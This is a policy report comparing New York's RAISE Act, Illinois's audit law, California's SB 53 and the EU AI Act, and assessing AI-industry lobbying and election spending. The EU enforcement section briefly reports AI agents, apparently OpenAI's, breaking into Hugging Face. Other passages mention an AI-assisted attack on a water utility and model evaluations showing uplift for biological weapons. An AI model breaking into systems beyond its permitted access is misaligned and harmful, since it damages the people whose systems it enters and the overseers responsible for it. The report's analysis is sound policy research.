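Hochul clearly asked for these changes. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she negotiated them with lawmakers as a "chapter amendment", a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then amend it. She signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to JD Supra, she presented the changes as a way to align New York with California. It is less certain how much developers influenced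 her, though CSIS thinks industry opposition probably led states to drop bans on risky releases.

New York and Illinois used California's SB 53 as a base and added to it. New York's amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline and requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas SB 53 requires only a description. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, which can make rules and charge developers for its costs. Illinois later adopted New York's deadline and a similar system of disclosure statements and fees.

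The New York legislature also justified writing industry practice into law by finding, in S. 8828, that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. The law should therefore mainly affect developers whose disclosure lags behind, which may include rich companies such as Meta and xAI.

### The return of the audit

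Advocates tried to require audits in all three states. As introduced, RAISE would have made large developers hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. CSIS reports that the audit requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped. California's SB 53 also lost its audit requirement, even though Newsom's own expert group had called independent risk assessment essential, so expert advice cannot explain the removal.

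The Illinois bill moved much faster. *IL SB0315*, on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, shows that SB 315 sat idle from April 2025 until 11 May 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment containing the AI text. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it unchanged six days later, 110 to 0.

The bill included the audit from the start of that process. At a hearing on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing would prevent his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Amendments the following week set qualifications for auditors and delayed the start of audits from 2027 to 2028. The state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI had all asked for amendments. Curran became a chief co-sponsor of the bill on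 27 May.

Two industry groups still objected. TechNet said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. The audit requirement begins at $500 million in revenue, so his members would have to grow a great deal before it applied to them. His stronger objection was that the audit broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework.

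The final duty limits the auditor's role. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days. According to WTOP, Scott Wisor of Secure AI pointed out that a company could follow a poor framework perfectly, pass its audit and still release something dangerous.

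The possible penalty is also small. A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, so if the audit cost $5 million, breaking the law would be cheaper. Developers that comply will probably do so to protect their reputation and their relations with regulators.

Cost cannot explain why the audit survived in Illinois but not in California, since California's law covers the same companies. California's audit would not have started until 2030, so if the timing of the expense had mattered, it should have been more acceptable than Illinois's.

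OpenAI's strategy changed. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield developers from what it called "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). At the time of Fortune's report, 741 state AI bills were pending. Congress then dropped a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. In April 2026, an OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* explains that states can create a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) also reports that a "key voice" suddenly changed position and backed the Illinois bill.

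This strategy explains OpenAI's support for a copy of SB 53 more easily than its support for an audit requirement that California's and New York's laws lacked. Such a copy was available in a separate Illinois bill. SB 3312, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, had a synopsis close to California's law and did not mention audits. The Senate sent it back to committee the day after passing SB 315.

Anthropic may have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse to support SB 315. In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability protection that it later disowned. Anthropic publicly opposed that bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI endorsed SB 315 within weeks. Opposing SB 315's modest audit requirement after that dispute could have further damaged OpenAI's reputation, but no direct evidence shows that this was why it endorsed the bill.

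**Incidents and new capabilities** also came at the right time for the bill. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model in April, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to it when the governor signed the bill. He also cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. In May, Wisor testified that three leading developers' own safety evaluations had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The companies' voluntary testing had given advocates evidence for a law. But alarm explains the bill's urgency better than it explains the annual compliance audit, because neither Mythos nor the weapons evaluations point specifically to that measure.

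The **politics of the state** might have mattered because the leading developers are based in California. Kwon had warned that companies could leave, and OpenAI's 2025 letter reminded Newsom that AI was adding billions to the state budget. Illinois had less to lose, but so did New York, and New York's final law does not require an audit either. Partisanship does not separate the states, since Democratic governors signed all three laws. The Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but no Republican in the Illinois House voted against the bill.

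New York is the most useful comparison because it shows that the industry's location alone cannot explain the outcomes. Between Hochul's signature in December and the Illinois votes in May, OpenAI changed its strategy and Mythos caused alarm, so timing cannot separate the effects of the two. The most plausible account is that advocates and the bill's sponsor put the audit requirement in the bill, alarm made legislators more willing to act, and the two developers' support removed an obstacle that had stopped audit requirements elsewhere. TechNet opposed both SB 53 and SB 315 as then written, so a trade group's opposition is evidently less effective when leading developers testify in favor of a bill.

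### Testing the CSIS finding

CSIS compared six state bills, including these four, with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It concluded that the most demanding versions had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The provisions that were dropped support this conclusion. None of the three state laws includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing dangerous models. All three are built around a published safety framework, which the leading developers already had.

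These cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states quickly moved towards SB 53 once California had settled on it. Many of the same companies, experts and campaigners also worked on several of the bills. New York might have kept a stricter law if California had passed one first. The pattern could therefore come from other states copying California's compromise, rather than from three separate decisions to follow industry practice.

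Illinois is a partial exception. CSIS found no agreement among governments on mandatory outside evaluation, and annual compliance audits were not standard industry practice in 2026. Two leading developers consented to the Illinois bill, but it did not simply copy what they already did. Consent from one developer is not enough, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Anthropic ended up supporting it. SB 53 became law while several trade groups still opposed it, so a bill does not need the whole industry's approval.

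A bill that resembles industry practice may still not pass. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows California's approach closely, but the state had not enacted it by June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends. A bill also needs a sponsor, a place on the calendar and a reason for legislators to act that year.

There is evidence both that concessions shaped the laws and that they were needed for the bills to become law, but the evidence that they shaped the laws is stronger. The California committee's analysis shows that legislators cut the penalty and the audit to satisfy opponents, and Schweikert reports that Illinois legislators amended their bill partly at Anthropic's request. The need for concessions is inferred from two governors' decisions. Newsom rejected a strict bill and signed a lighter one, and Hochul signed RAISE once lawmakers had agreed to lighten it. Neither decision shows how small a concession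 would have been enough. For example, Newsom might have signed SB 53 even with a $10 million penalty, in which case cutting the penalty changed the law but wasn't necessary to get it signed.

In Illinois, developers may have helped drive legislation rather than merely permit it. Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists were urging lawmakers to help create a national standard, so the companies gave legislators a reason to act as well as removing an objection. The companies then used the Illinois result in Washington. On 2 June 2026, less than a week after the Illinois House vote, OpenAI published a federal blueprint that would write all three states' measures into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

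Michigan's H.B. 4668 could be a harder test of the CSIS pattern. It would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on models in a year, and it combines mandatory audits with a much lower threshold for covered models, $5 million in computing costs. If Michigan passed it in that form over the leading developers' objections, the CSIS pattern would be considerably weaker. If legislators raised the threshold but kept the audits, that would suggest Illinois had changed what developers will accept.

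## Why did the European Union regulate with few frontier developers of its own?

The European Union was already negotiating a broad AI law when ChatGPT appeared, so it could add rules for AI models to that bill. It could impose them on American companies because those companies wanted to sell in Europe. Europe's own developers were small and hoped to catch up, which probably gave some governments a reason to oppose the rules.

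### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. Early drafts regulated only particular uses of AI, as Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. For example, they would have imposed duties on a company selling software to screen job applicants, but not on the developer of the model inside it. This approach made less sense after November 2022, when ChatGPT showed that a single model could write code, answer medical questions and screen applicants. According to CSIS, the EU scrambled to modify the Act in 2023.

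The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets two levels of duties for model developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must also give information to companies that build on the model.

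Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models, including by red-teaming them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

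| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models | 10^26 operations |
| **Revenue threshold** | None | $500 million for most duties |
| **Harms** | Include large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
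| **Power to take a model off the market** | Yes | No |

The EU rules can therefore reach developers that the US state laws mostly exempt. If training at 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, training at 10^25 costs about $10 million at the same price per operation. The Future Society's estimates for an earlier version of the Act imply that compliance would cost roughly €1 million for such a model, about a tenth of the training cost. If EU legislators had regulated only because developers could easily pay, they would probably have set a higher threshold or exempted companies with little revenue.

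### The dispute of November 2023

The European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on the final text. In autumn 2023 Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, was making progress on a plan for stricter duties on more powerful models when France, Germany and Italy objected.

France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, according to Reuters' *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They opposed statutory rules for foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, and did not want to introduce "untested norms", as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Developers would have had to adopt a code, but Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reports that they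 would have faced no sanctions at first for breaking it.

France and Germany each had a company developing foundation models in the hope of catching up with the American leaders. Mistral, a Paris company less than a year old, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, both pressed for lighter rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the three governments had made a U-turn under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

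That is a commentator's interpretation of their motives, and it doesn't show who persuaded whom. A government that wanted a European rival to OpenAI might have objected without any lobbying. Italy had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, so hopes for a national champion explain its position less well.

The Commission responded with a compromise that kept stricter duties for stronger models but weakened the rules overall. AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure. Negotiators reached a deal in December.

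The deal kept binding duties and fines, which the three governments had tried to avoid. Codes remained, but as a way for developers to show that they comply with the law. The Act also relaxes some documentation duties for models that developers release openly, as Mistral did, unless those models pose systemic risk.

The Parliament's version was probably stricter on testing than the final Act. The Future Society included outside evaluations in its cost estimate for the Parliament's version, while CSIS notes that the final Act does not require them. The 10^25 threshold also exempted Mistral from the stricter duties at first, because its models were then far smaller.

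Hopes for domestic champions therefore probably weakened the rules, though it is unclear by how much. American developers also wanted to avoid outside evaluation, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha cannot account for every concession. The demand for self-regulation failed even though the EU's three largest countries supported it.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, so thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice that explains how developers can meet them. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for developers of the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still meet the Act's duties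 and demonstrate compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the Code of Practice. Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Google warned at the time that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

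xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that part of the Act and the code promoted AI safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta signed nothing, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

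Ability to pay does not explain who signed. Meta refused, though it could have afforded to comply as easily as Google, which signed. Aleph Alpha also signed, though it was far poorer than either. Meta's refusal is consistent with its late and narrow safety framework.

xAI's decision is more surprising, because its final safety framework was already overdue. It announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reported, and it published the framework in August, the month in which the EU duties took effect. The law may have moved xAI where a voluntary promise had not, but the dates are the only evidence of a connection.

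### Competitiveness and the Digital Omnibus

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the Commission that Europe was losing ground economically, partly because of burdensome regulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Teichmann places in the debate that followed Draghi's report.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that act as safety components in regulated products, a year later.

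The legislators said they delayed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. They cited competitiveness more directly when they called for common standards to help companies that must obey several product laws at once. Concern about competitiveness made legislators more willing to simplify the Act, but the missing standards better explain the delay.

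The Omnibus does not amend the articles that contain the 10^25 threshold, the duties for general-purpose models, the Commission's powers to enforce them or the fines. It simplifies how the Commission assesses a code of practice and states that such codes do not create a legal presumption of compliance. It also gives the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, authority over more of the systems that developers build on their own models.

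Concern about competitiveness was therefore not enough to weaken the frontier rules. Frontier developers already had the code of practice, so they did not have to wait for standards. The frontier rules also apply to only a few companies, mostly American, whereas the high-risk duties would have applied to many European businesses. This pattern is consistent with a wish to protect European companies, but the difference in readiness alone could explain it.

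Developers have had to meet the frontier duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Legislators had fixed the enforcement date two years in advance, so it was not a response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face just beforehand.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the training summaries they had not published.

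Incidents did influence how the Commission used its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

The AI Office may struggle to check developers' answers. Three nonprofits told EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, only 38 of them in its AI safety team.

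### Access to the European market

The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A company in California must therefore comply to keep selling in Europe.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and a new model would raise its revenue by 20% everywhere.

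| Response to an EU rule | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Do the compliance work | $5 million a year, for example |
| Delay the model by 30 days in the EU only | $33 million in lost revenue |
| Delay the model by 30 days worldwide | $164 million in lost revenue |
| Leave the EU | $2 billion a year in lost revenue |

A worldwide delay would have to last a full year to cost this developer as much as losing a year of EU sales. The EU can therefore demand a lot before leaving its market becomes cheaper than complying. The limit depends on how much a developer earns in Europe, so a wealthy company with few European customers could still leave.

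Controlling access to its market gives the EU less power over models people have already downloaded, and it cannot stop someone outside Europe from using an AI agent to attack European computers. Uuk reports that the EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that incidents often cross borders.

The US government can also penalize the EU for enforcing its laws. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

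Access to the EU market seems to have permitted the AI Act's duties for models rather than driven them. If American developers could have ignored the Act, these duties would have applied mainly to Mistral, Aleph Alpha and a few others, and France and Germany would have had a much stronger case against the duties. But the EU market was just as large in 2021, when the draft Act had no duties for models. The release of ChatGPT more likely drove their adoption, because legislators added them soon afterward. They could do so quickly because the bill already existed.

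European businesses that use AI may also have favoured the duties. Many more of them build products on foreign models than develop frontier models, and the Act requires developers to give them information they need for their own compliance. In July 2026 the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" about the Hugging Face attack. That complaint came long after the Act passed, so it is weak evidence of what drove the law.

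The European case shows that a jurisdiction with a large market can regulate without rich developers of its own. Having such developers is also not enough to produce a law. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but has no federal frontier law, and Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has kept to what Teichmann calls a "pro-innovation, context-driven approach".

Regulation might still be possible only if there are rich developers somewhere in the world. The EU's case is not a test of that claim, because Google and Microsoft could already afford to comply when the EU wrote its rules.

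## What have lobbying and campaign money achieved?

Lobbying has helped weaken several frontier safety laws. But the industry has not achieved its biggest aim in Washington, a federal law overriding state AI laws, even though its allies spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. It is harder to tell whether money has kept Congress from passing a safety law, because most bills fail anyway.

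### The race between policymakers and the industry

The capacity explanation predicts that regulation becomes easier as developers grow richer. Steven Callander of Stanford's business school predicts the opposite, because a growing industry may become strong enough to block rules before policymakers know which ones they need. He assumes that policymakers learn mainly by seeing what happens when people use a technology, so they also learn faster as the industry grows.

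Suppose policymakers will know what to do only once the industry's revenue reaches $40 billion a year, but the industry can block any rule once its revenue reaches $20 billion. Slowing the industry's growth would not help, because it would still reach $20 billion first. Policymakers would have to learn sooner, perhaps by testing models in laboratories, or stop the industry from turning its revenue into political power.

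Callander suggests two ways to do the second. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency early, ideally a new one, because companies find it harder to pressure an agency than to pressure elected officials. They could also shape the industry so that the richest companies are not also the ones with many employees and a popular message. Companies in a politically divided industry may also reveal more of what they know when they lobby.

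Callander counts money as one of four sources of an industry's political power, along with the number of votes in the industry and its supply chain, the public's sympathy, and where the industry's voters live. In 2026 AI developers had plenty of money but little sympathy. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing political groups.

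These weaknesses may explain why three states passed frontier laws while developers' revenue was growing rapidly. They also make the theory hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any defeat of a rich industry by saying it lacked one of the other three sources of power.

### What developers spend on lobbying

Anthropic reported spending $5.64 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI reported spending $3.75 million. These totals add the half-year figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* to the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Both companies spent more in the third quarter than in any previous quarter.

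Older technology companies spend more. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company.

These totals vary by source. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog group POGO, puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two companies used the lobbying law's.

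Lobbying costs developers almost nothing compared with their revenue. Anthropic's revenue of $185 million a day covered its third-quarter lobbying budget in about 16 minutes. That budget was roughly double its highest quarterly spending in 2025, which UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) puts at slightly above $1 million, but its revenue grew much faster over the same period. Anthropic probably lobbies more because Congress is considering more measures that affect it, not because it can now afford to. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress.

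Much of this lobbying has little to do with frontier safety. Anthropic's third-quarter filing covered children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, but also on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

A filing also does not show which side a company took on the subjects it lists, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Anthropic has lobbied for its own draft federal safety bill, according to Mother Jones (2026), so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

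Filings under the federal lobbying law also leave out lobbying of state legislators, who wrote the frontier laws.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began operating in August 2025. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network a few months later to oppose it.

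| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light regulation under one national set of rules | Stronger safeguards, with no preemption unless there is a strong federal standard |
| **Largest known donors** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, none of it for elections |
| **Money it says it raised** | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by June 2026 |
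| **Reported election spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates for Congress it backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Elected** | 41, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 |

NDTV Profit reported the spending and results. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives Andreessen's and Horowitz's donations, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) gives the Brockmans'. Andreessen and Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds shares in OpenAI, and Brockman is OpenAI's president.

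These groups announce much larger sums than appear in some official filings. Leading the Future's main committee reported raising $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, while the group announced $125 million for its whole network, which includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

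Adding transfers between committees to what the recipients spend also counts the same dollars twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee paid out $52.16 million by 14 October 2026, of which $47 million went to other committees.

Stan reports that a tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks' own totals add up to about $117 million. Part of the difference is money the networks spent elsewhere, including more than $2 million from Leading the Future on the Florida governor's race.

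Anthropic gave Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group may use the money only for public education and policy work. This restriction has a limited effect because Anthropic's money can pay for work that other donors would have funded, leaving more of their money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

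Meta runs its own committees. It put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills and $65 million into two others, Axios reported.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

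Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains. The group was therefore fighting over what the law required, not whether New York should have one.

Bores's defeat does not show that the attack worked. His side lost despite spending nearly twice as much, and he might have lost to Lasher without any AI money in the race. Even if the advertisements decided the result, the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

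The campaign also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned plans to give another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In June Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against Leading the Future's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

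A defeat like this can still deter other legislators. Spending records don't show when a legislator decides not to sponsor a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the general election.

### Other races

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but the comparison is misleading because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates whose seats were safe in the general election. If 40 of its 48 candidates were certain to win anyway, its money could have changed the result only in the other eight races, and its candidates won one of those.

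Before the election, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) compared federal records with independent ratings of how close each race was. It found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, while the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Spending on primaries makes sense because voters know less about the candidates. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future hoped its primary spending would also influence candidates' views on AI.

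| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from two committees linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Congress, Montana | $590,428 for Aaron Flint from Leading the Future's Republican arm; Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, spent against Flint | Flint lost |
| House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee backing Scott Wiener, author of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Wiener won |
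| Governor, Florida | More than $2 million for Byron Donalds from Leading the Future | Donalds won |

The Montana result may not be a victory for the safety side, because the Republican Party's poor election explains it at least as well. Stan reports that most of the Republicans that either AI camp backed in close races lost. To isolate the money's effect, an analyst would have to compare similar races in which AI groups did and did not spend, rather than count winners.

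Winning candidates do not always side with their donors, either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. By contrast, Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the group supported with nearly $600,000, stressed the need to preserve innovation and competitiveness.

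### The campaign for preemption

Preemption is the clearest test of the industry's influence, because several companies asked for it openly. In their 2025 submissions on President Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted federal law to override at least some state AI rules, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. OpenAI wanted to replace those rules with a "purely voluntary" framework. Anthropic did not mention preemption, but TechNet, a trade group it belongs to, proposed halting state laws on frontier models until national standards existed.

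Republicans in Congress went further than many of these companies had asked. They added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill, without adding any federal AI rules to replace the state ones. A state that accepted part of a new $500 million broadband fund and did not comply with the moratorium risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, paid for advertisements supporting the plan.

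This design gave Congress little leverage over New York, one of the states most likely to regulate. New York's broadband funding equalled 0.3% of its state budget, while Montana's equalled 22%. New York could have refused the new money and kept its laws at little cost.

The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, which should have made the moratorium easier to pass. But in July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which Republican governors, conservative groups and a bipartisan coalition of 40 state attorneys general had opposed. The margin probably exaggerates its unpopularity among senators, because a few days earlier its opponents were still trying to secure the four Republican votes they needed. The vote does show that very few senators wanted to defend it once it was going to lose.

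The White House then tried other ways to preempt state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again using broadband funding as leverage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to override state laws, and Illinois passed its audit law two months later.

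By July, Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to override state AI laws, CNBC reported. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, still said preemption would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described bipartisan opposition to "preempting with nothing". Even Public First's Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law, so the two campaign networks disagree mainly about what Congress should offer in return. The latest plan for the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws remain in force.

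Preemption is difficult for the industry because it requires a new federal law. Both houses must pass the bill, 41 senators can normally block it, and the president can veto it. The same obstacles help companies that want to stop a federal safety law, so the industry's failure to get the moratorium passed is weak evidence about its power to block such a law.

### What companies tell regulators

Companies can also influence rules after a law has passed. US agencies generally have to invite and consider written comments from the public before making a proposed rule final. Critics fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match.

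Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and removed very short attachments, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

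| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses cited less evidence than every group except individuals. They cited websites far more often than research. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade groups cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests companies leave much of the legal argument to their trade groups.

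Tran and colleagues also found that businesses did not cite their own work more often than others did, contrary to what the researchers had expected and what earlier research on public health had found. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to commenters' own work, and 13 of them were civil society organisations while 10 were businesses. However, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

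The results are evidence against one kind of information capture but do not rule out others. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, or give regulators information in private meetings. Short lists of sources would also be consistent with Callander and Li's argument that developers hide what they know about harms.

Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not whether agencies acted on it. They cite earlier research that found businesses disproportionately influenced final rules, and a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The evidence also has limited relevance to frontier safety, because state legislatures have made most of the US rules on that subject.

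### Why spending totals say little about influence

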